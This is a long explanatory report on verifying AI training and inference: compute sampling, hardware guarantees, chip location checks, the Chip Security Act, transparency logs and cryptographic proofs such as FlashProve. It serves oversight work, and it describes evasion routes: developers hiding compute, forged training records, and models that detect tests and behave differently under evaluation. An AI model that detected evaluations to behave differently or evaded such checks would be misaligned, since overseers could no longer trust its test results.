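If 1% of a run's segments are false, a random sample of 300 segments has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. That chance is nearly the same whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million, so checking a long run need not take more work if the segments are short. The same arithmetic applies when an auditor samples 300 texts from a training set.

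Dividing the run into shorter segments reduces the computation needed to check a fixed number of them, but can require much more storage. With 10,000 segments, re-running 300 takes 3% of the original computation. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that would take 1,000 chips about 87 days, if each has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of it. With 100,000 segments, it would take less than nine days, but the developer might have to store a copy of the unfinished model for every segment. At several terabytes each, the copies would take up hundreds of petabytes.

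Sampling is also much better at finding widespread falsification than a single false segment. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A developer that wanted to hide a brief period of training on forbidden data might accept that risk.

Re-running honestly reported training may produce slightly different weights, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. The verifier can allow for small differences, but a dishonest developer may then be able to construct data or code that reproduces the declared weights closely enough to pass. Baker and colleagues list testing for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

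### Finding work that nobody recorded

If each chip numbers and timestamps its certificates, a verifier with a list of the chips can look for gaps. A chip that produced no certificates for a week may have been broken or idle, and the developer would have to show which. This works only if the developer cannot switch off the recording and then reset the chip's clock and counter.

Power meters outside the chips provide a check that does not rely on the chips' own software. An inspector could estimate from a site's power use how much computing took place, then subtract the declared work. But a developer could hide work by understating how efficiently its declared work ran. Suppose it declares a 90-day run at 40% of the chips' peak speed, when its software achieves 50%. The run takes only 72 days, which leaves 18 for something else, and the power readings are consistent with busy chips throughout.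 The inspector therefore needs to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, and working that out is another open research problem on Baker and colleagues' list.

Accounting of this kind also becomes less useful as sites grow. By the earlier estimate, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. A 5% error in the accounts would be 1.85 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 18 runs at California's threshold. Power meters could help enforce a limit on much larger runs, but for runs near today's thresholds the inspector would need nearly complete certificates.

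### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rival states that might agree to limit AI but would not trust each other's claims. The proposal draws on 18 expert interviews and covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Cost and existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common; strong ones face unsolved problems, including untrusted suppliers | Insecure chips may need replacing |
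| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research on the devices and the analysis | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computation, and trusted chips re-run samples | Needs research on forged records and on efficiency | Fits existing chips, but needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and probably a separate cluster |
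| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon | No new hardware |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | No new hardware |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use for other purposes | No new hardware |

Having several layers helps because they should fail in different ways. A stolen signing key would defeat the chip's own log but not affect a power meter. An engineer who knows about a secret run can report it even if the developer has fooled every device. Baker and colleagues think a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, so the others would provide redundancy.

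If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, the six together would miss 1.6% of violations (0.5⁶). But the layers are not fully independent. Network taps and analog sensors could both depend on the same trusted cluster, and a government that frightens engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. If the six layers were only as effective as three independent ones, they would miss 12.5% of violations (0.5³).

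Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until the research progresses substantially. They also warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power, and suggest restricting it to large-scale computing.

Some of this hardware would be excessive for a company that wants to reassure its own regulator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a cloud provider could be a trusted intermediary within one country. Special hardware becomes more useful when the developer owns its chips, or when no intermediary is acceptable to both sides.

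### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned, goes beyond recording. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, would let a developer bind itself to rules about what its chips will do in future. It has two main parts:

- A *guarantee processor* sits beside or inside the AI chip, watches its work and checks it against the rules. In the strongest design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the AI chip itself.
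- A *secure enclosure* surrounds both. For claims about past work, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible signs. For promises about future work, the enclosure must also permanently disable the chip when it detects tampering. Otherwise the developer could break the device open and carry on.

Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open so that outsiders can look for backdoors. The rules could be updated, because nobody can predict which ones will be needed. The device would accept an update only if enough of the named parties approved it, and these might include the developer, a regulator and a foreign government. In one worked example from the proposal, the hardware counts operations across many chips during training, which could turn a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations into a limit that the hardware enforces.

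Their rough guide to an acceptable cost increase is 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require flexHEG and 20% if there is high-level support. These are engineering goals, not estimates of what flexHEG would cost.

They also aim for large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centres built this decade may stay in use for years. Building the guarantee processor into AI chips would take much longer. They estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began today, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

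The faster options are weaker:

- A device could plug into a spare slot in an existing server and read the AI chip's memory. An attacker may be able to feed it false data or disconnect it. Nvidia's current protection for confidential data also blocks such outside access to memory, so a developer might have to choose between the two.
- New firmware could make existing chips stop unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed their authorisation. The chip maker would usually have to sign this firmware. An attacker with physical access could sometimes bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.
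- Software on the server's central processor could log the work inside a TEE. This is the easiest to introduce, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already developing versions in 2025, but it inherits the TEE's weaknesses, which matter most when the developer owns the machine.

### Checking where a chip is

A verifier cannot notice missing certificates without knowing which chips exist and where they are. Work on locating chips has moved faster than work on recording what they do, because the US government wants to stop chips from being smuggled to China.

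The leading method measures a delay. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance can be at most:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of the server. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since a busy network could also have caused the delay. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

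The method assumes that the identity key is still inside the chip. If a smuggler extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines confirm that they are still together. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, though the check would not reveal where it had gone.

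CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, compared location methods on their accuracy, security, repeatability and how easily others could verify them. It favoured delay measurements, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET concluded that this approach would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that its shortcomings had received too little attention. An earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The difference is probably due in part to the cost of sending inspectors to data centres, which a software-only system avoids.

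### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses server data and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs, known as "neoclouds". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed into audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. Epoch AI put the world's capacity in January at over 15 million H100-equivalents, so even if each tracked GPU were worth several H100s, the software would cover only a few per cent of the total.

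The arrangement makes Nvidia both the seller of the chips and the source of evidence about where they went. Three days after the announcement, senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. They also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that measure and report locations, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia could still supply the software.

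Even reliable evidence of a chip's location is little evidence of safety. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what. A chip can stay in its approved rack in Singapore while a customer elsewhere uses it to train an undeclared model. Location checks help mainly by making it harder to build a hidden data centre from chips that are supposed to be somewhere else.

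### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then sought to add it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed, but the measures are not yet law.

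The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism need not be in the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. If the department accepted legal attestations alone, an exporter might comply by supplying a signed statement, which the government would have to take on trust. The budget office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

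*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the Act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. An operator with enough warning could borrow chips to fill the racks that smuggled ones had left empty. An inspector could catch this by checking each chip's cryptographic identity instead of counting boxes. Rehman also notes that exporters would have to report failed checks and signs of tampering, but that the government's register of chip locations would be optional. Without a register, it would be hard to tell which chips had never reported.

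Manufacturers oppose the bill. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in the group's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the group, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence that tracking is feasible, but does not show that the tool would withstand a determined smuggler.

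### Backdoors and kill switches

Any new component that can observe a chip gives attackers another target. Nvidia has objected to such proposals with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the passage it quotes states only that nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. This would not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily.

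The objection is weak against delay measurements, which need only a signed reply and do not expose the data the chip is processing. It is much stronger against flexHEG, because an enclosure that can permanently disable a chip is a kill switch. If false alarms destroyed one chip in 10,000 each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose ten a year, a minor loss. But a flaw that let an attacker trigger every enclosure at once could destroy all the chips at the site.

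Control over updates also creates a political risk. A foreign customer may reasonably fear that the US government would use the mechanism in a trade dispute, or that the manufacturer would use it to enforce its prices. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and requiring several parties to approve any change. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action. Shared approval helps if the parties have different interests and keep their keys safe. But some updates could change the rules for approving later updates, so a group that gained enough approvals once might be able to keep control.

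A developer that only wants to prove what it has already done can avoid most of this risk by using tamper-evident hardware that records a chip's work but cannot stop the chip.

### Chips already sold

New requirements also leave out chips already in use. The Chip Security Act would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not cover chips smugglers have already delivered. Software checks could cover many legitimate older chips, since Nvidia says its GPUs can already collect the necessary data, but an operator with something to hide would not install the software.

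Old chips can still be used for training runs above a fixed threshold, although supporters can argue from Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years that these chips soon stop mattering for the most advanced models. About 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and newer chips will not change that. Better training methods may also let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. A government that wanted to rule out undeclared runs of that size would have to find the old chips and inspect them, or pay their owners to retire them.

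## Cryptographic proofs about training and inference

Recording hardware helps only if a verifier can trust its maker and find every chip. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the maker. A developer can produce a proof on any machine, even one it has tampered with, and a customer can check it on an ordinary computer. If the proof system is sound, a developer that ran the wrong model has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. The proofs take a lot of extra computation, though much less than they did a year ago. They all start from the commitment, which takes almost no computation.

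### Commitments and hash trees

The simplest commitment is a hash of the data together with a long random number. Without the random number, outsiders could identify data that is easy to guess. If a developer published only the hash of the word "failed", anyone could hash "passed" and "failed" and see which one matched. With the random number, outsiders learn nothing until the developer reveals both the data and the number. The developer cannot then claim to have written "passed", because nobody knows a feasible way to find a second text and number with the same hash.

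If a developer hashed all its records together, it would have to reveal all of them to prove anything about one. A *hash tree*, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, avoids this. Suppose a developer has the results of eight safety tests, R1 to R8:

1. It hashes each result with its own random number, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes these in pairs, so that h12 = hash(h1, h2), and likewise for h34, h56 and h78.
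3. It hashes the pairs in the same way to get h1234 and h5678.
4. It publishes the *root*, hash(h1234, h5678).

To prove to an insurer that R3 belongs to the set, the developer gives her R3, its random number and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She computes h3, then combines it with h4 to get h34, with h12 to get h1234, and with h5678 to get the root. If her root matches the published one, R3 was in the set when the developer published the root and has not changed since. She learns nothing about the other seven results. Doubling the set adds only one hash to the proof, so a set of a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

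But if the developer ran a ninth test and left it out of the tree, the proofs for the other eight would still pass. The developer could also give its regulator one root and its customers another.

### How the web exposed false certificates

Web browsers once had a similar problem. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a *certificate authority*, a company that attests that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Any authority that browsers trusted could issue a certificate for any site, and the site's owner might never find out.

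In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it did not warn the public and missed one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google had built a list of its own genuine keys into its Chrome browser, which therefore showed a warning, and the interception was discovered in late August after a user in Iran asked about the warning on a forum. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which was bankrupt within weeks.

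Google engineers then designed *Certificate Transparency*, whose specification was published in 2013. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, each a hash tree that should only grow. The log's operator regularly signs the tree's root. The operator can prove with a few hashes that a certificate is in the log, and that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to include them. An attacker who wants a false certificate to work in Chrome therefore has to expose it to the site's owner, who can watch the logs but may still notice it too late to prevent harm.

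Google has also used the logs to correct a company's account of its own mistakes. In September 2015 it found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The issuer, Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, said that it had issued 23 unauthorised certificates as tests. Google searched the logs for a few minutes and found more, and Symantec then raised its count to 164 certificates for existing sites and 2,458 for sites that nobody had registered. Without the logs, outsiders would probably have had to accept the figure of 23.

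### What a log of AI claims would catch

AI developers could keep similar logs of their tests, incidents and models. The entries could be commitments, so the logs need not reveal secrets.

| Logged item | What the log could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each safety test, before it starts | Unpublished failures, or a test that the developer repeated until the model passed | Tests that the developer never entered |
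| Each alert and incident report, on the day | Backdated or rewritten accounts | Incidents that nobody noticed or entered |
| Each model version in service | Versions that no evaluator has tested | Models that only the company's staff use |

Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates and site owners know which certificates are genuine. A regulator could similarly refuse to consider any test result without an earlier log entry. Finding an equivalent to the site owners is harder. An incident's victims are the obvious people to notice that it is missing from the log, but the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about its models' intrusions had not noticed them.

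An incident log would be most useful for establishing when records were written. If OpenAI had logged a cryptographic commitment to each alert as it arrived in May, June and July, METR could have confirmed those dates without relying on OpenAI's own copies.

### Turning a model's arithmetic into a proof

A *zero-knowledge proof* can establish which weights produced a particular answer, whereas a log of model versions shows only which weights a developer says it is serving. The proof establishes that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the statement is that the weights behind a published commitment produce this answer when given this prompt.

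*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the main components of cryptographic proofs about training and inference. Suppose a tiny network has two secret weights, 2 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A customer sends the inputs 3 and 4 and receives the answer 2.

1. The developer writes the calculation as equations, or *constraints*: a = w₁ × 3, b = w₂ × 4 and s = a + b. The weights w₁ and w₂ must be the ones in its published commitment.
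2. Replacing negative numbers with zero is neither addition nor multiplication. The developer instead proves that the pair (s, answer) appears in a public table of correct inputs and outputs.
3. It fills in the hidden values (a = 6, b = −4, s = 2), encodes them as polynomials and commits to those.
4. The constraints hold only if certain polynomials are equal, which the verifier tests at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If there are p points to choose from, a false calculation passes this test with probability at most d/p. With a degree of one billion and 2¹²⁸ points, that is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.
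5. Instead of waiting for a verifier to pick the point, the developer computes it from a hash of its own commitments. It cannot freely choose a convenient point, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

The customer sees the inputs, the answer and the proof. The answers may still help someone copy the model, as they would without a proof.

A large model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and the proof has to account for all of them. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, while AI chips normally compute with rounded decimals, so developers usually first convert the model to a whole-number version, which may not behave exactly like the original.

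### FlashProve

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's answers still took thousands of times longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gave a typical time of hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

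In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with outside cryptographers and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open model. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) describes two phases. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. It then answers requests as usual and proves the answers afterwards in batches.

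Much of FlashProve's speed comes from three design choices. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters on each token, and FlashProve's work grows with that number instead of the full 400 billion. The prover can process the tokens of a finished answer together, whereas a model has to generate them one at a time. The prover also loads the weights one layer at a time from ordinary memory, so a single H100 is enough.

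The following speeds come from different hardware and test conditions.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes per query |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
| Earlier proof of the same Maverick model | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |
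| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the figure of 14.3 hours to Anthropic's post. FlashProve's rate is more than 5,000 times higher, though better hardware may account for some of the difference. Attestable's figure is the company's own. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by 12 August Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

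FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. For a single request of 1,024 tokens, the rate falls to about 17 tokens per second, but the proof is ready in about a minute. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

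Proving an answer takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, or 94 times when the comparison servers are busiest. Few providers would prove every answer at that rate, but they could prove a sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the GPU time. By the same arithmetic as for segments of a training run, checking 300 randomly chosen answers would probably expose a provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers.

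As with those segments, customers would have to choose the sample afterwards. The provider would also have to sign every answer when sending it, so it could not later deny sending those from the cheaper model. IMMACULATE, a system that Scaramuzza and colleagues summarise, similarly attaches full proofs to a random sample of answers and links the rest in a chain of hashes.

### What FlashProve can't yet do

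FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is enough for a short exchange but far too little for many tests of AI agents. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an overview from the research group FAR.AI, suggests that real-time proofs of leading models' answers are increasingly plausible in the coming years. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also prove complete answers, covering every token the model generates.

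A software bug could also undermine the proofs. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But the team does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand.

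The program that produces the proofs has no such formal check. An error in it should not make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights, so the developer has more reason than its customers to worry about such errors. Anthropic calls the whole project "intermediate progress".

An evaluator could use such proofs to tie a safety test to the model that customers use. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove that a private model with fixed weights achieved a stated score. If later answers came with proofs that referred to the same commitment to the weights, a customer would know that the tested weights had produced those answers. At FlashProve's rate, proving 100,000 tokens of test answers would take about 15 minutes. Where customers trust the chip maker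 and whoever has physical access to the machine, protected hardware can make the same link with less computation.

### Running the answer again

A checker who is allowed to see the weights can run the model again, so she doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. But she can't compare the results digit by digit, because of the same rounding differences that affect re-run training. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds down each time and gets 100, but if it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 101.

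*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, which the provider sends with the answer. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint lets the checker measure how far apart two runs are and accept small differences. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two runs used different kinds of GPU.

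These results are very good, but they do not show that the method would catch a provider that designed a cheaper model specifically to stay within the tolerance. The checker must also have a copy of the weights, which is easy for open models because anyone can download them. For a private model, the developer would need to agree to share the weights with a checker whom customers also trust.

Priveri, another system in Scaramuzza and colleagues' survey, splits the computation among several parties, who run the model jointly without seeing each other's data. It inserts test inputs at random places to catch any party that departs from the committed model. It depends on the parties not colluding, and it offers a probability of detection rather than a cryptographic guarantee for each answer.

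### Proving how a model was trained

*Proof-of-learning*, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies the same idea to training by re-running a sample of the training steps. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and the data used between them. A verifier then repeats the training between some of these copies and accepts small numerical differences in the results. The method was originally meant to settle disputes over ownership, since someone who had stolen a finished model would have no record of training it.

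Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who steals a model could forge a record of training it. The thief invents a series of unfinished models that leads to the stolen one, then makes tiny changes to the training data until each step appears to produce the next model. The forgery passes because the verifier has to allow for rounding, and it can take less computation than honest training. In 2023, Congyu Fang and colleagues found further attacks that worked under different verification settings. They concluded that researchers would need to understand the training process better before they could prove any such scheme secure.

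*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) adds a check on the training data. The developer commits to a *training transcript*, which contains the data in order, the code and the saved models. Models usually predict text they have just trained on better than similar text they have not yet reached, so the transcript is suspect if a saved model does not do this for the text that the transcript places just before it. The check caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but it is less likely to reveal a small amount of extra data, which might still be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

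In these methods the verifier sees the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would hide both from the verifier and leave no rounding tolerance to exploit, but it has to cover the calculation that updates the weights as well as the one that produces an answer.

| Method | Largest or main model tested | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (2021) | ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters | Data and saved models |
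| Training transcripts (2023) | Mainly GPT-2, 124 million | Data and saved models |
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and a recommendation model | Only the proof and public results |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million | Only the proof and public results |
| zkLoRA (2025) | Llama models of up to 13 billion, fine-tuning only | Only the proof and public results |

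Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images (3,125 steps) would take about 33 days. zkLoRA handles far larger models because it proves only a light form of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Its proof does not cover how the developer trained the original model, which is usually where most of the data and computation went.

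Nobody has come close to cryptographically proving a leading model's full training run. If a training prover had FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving a 90-day run would occupy the same chips for almost 18 years. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 segments and proved a random 300, the proofs would still take about twice as much computation as the training. Proving 300 of 100,000 segments would take about 22% as much computation as the training, which a government might consider acceptable for a few very large runs.

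Research groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computation a training run used, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. These could give a regulator a reliable count for a declared run. The proof would also have to show that the run began from fresh random weights, for example by deriving them from a public random number. Otherwise a developer could do most of the training first, call the result its starting point and prove only the rest.

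### Auditing software and data without seeing them

ZKAudit lets an outside auditor check a developer's training data without seeing it. The developer first proves that it trained its weights on a committed dataset. The auditor then supplies a program, such as one that searches the dataset for copyrighted works. The developer runs the program on the same data and weights, and gives the auditor the result with a proof that it is correct.

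Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that software has flaws. The Cheesecloth system produced proofs that old versions of widely used programs contained serious flaws, including the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, without revealing how to trigger them. Before publishing the details of a flaw, an outside researcher could use such a proof to convince an AI developer's customers that its software was unsafe. The method would not suit a researcher who has found a general weakness but cannot yet write a precise program that demonstrates it.

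Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework, ZKMLOps, that organises such proofs into a repeatable audit. Their example is a financial company that has to show which approved model it used to assess a risk, and on what data. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs best suit on-demand audits, where an auditor asks about a particular decision, and that methods that need less computation suit a continuous stream of answers. They describe the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the company has complied with the law.

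This division of work is sensible because a mathematical proof can only establish a precisely stated claim. It can guarantee that a search of a dataset ran correctly, but not that the search was a good one. If an auditor searches for exact copies of a novel, a copy with one changed comma will pass. She can search for similar passages instead, but then she has to decide how similar is too similar, and a thorough paraphrase may pass anyway.

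A false licence label stays false inside a proof, so someone still has to check the contracts, as with a signed data manifest.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which software behaved differently under test. The software detected test conditions and reduced emissions only then. Cryptography alone would not have exposed this, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that the software was identical would have been valid. Proofs and hardware attestations of a model's score have the same weakness if the model detects the test, and neither can rule out a second model that the developer never declared.

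### When the cryptography itself weakens

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), the statement is a strong sign that no cryptographic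 catastrophe is imminent.

Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the findings affect any particular audit report, log or attestation. But the announcement is a good reason to plan for the failure of any one algorithm, because people may need to rely on signed evidence for years. If an auditor signs a report in 2026 and somebody learns to forge that kind of signature in 2029, the forger could produce a false report dated 2026. A developer could also disown a genuine report that had become embarrassing by calling it a forgery.

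The auditor can prevent this by having the old report signed again with a stronger algorithm while the original signature is still trustworthy. The new signature needs a reliable date, which a public log can supply. If the records are in a hash tree, one new signature on the root covers all of them. But if the hash function itself is failing, the auditor must build a new tree from the original records, so a rule to preserve evidence should cover the records as well as their hashes.

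Verifiers also have to stop accepting new reports signed with the old algorithm, or a forger will use it. During the changeover, an auditor can attach two signatures made with different algorithms and tell verifiers to require both, so that a forger would have to defeat both algorithms.

Replacing a broken algorithm is routine work in an auditor's software. It is harder in chips, because some hold their first keys and checking code in a form that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. If those rely on the broken algorithm, the owner may have to replace the chip. A provider using FlashProve could commit to its weights again under a new scheme in about 39 minutes if the new scheme were as fast, but it would also have to redo the proofs for any old answers that customers still relied on.
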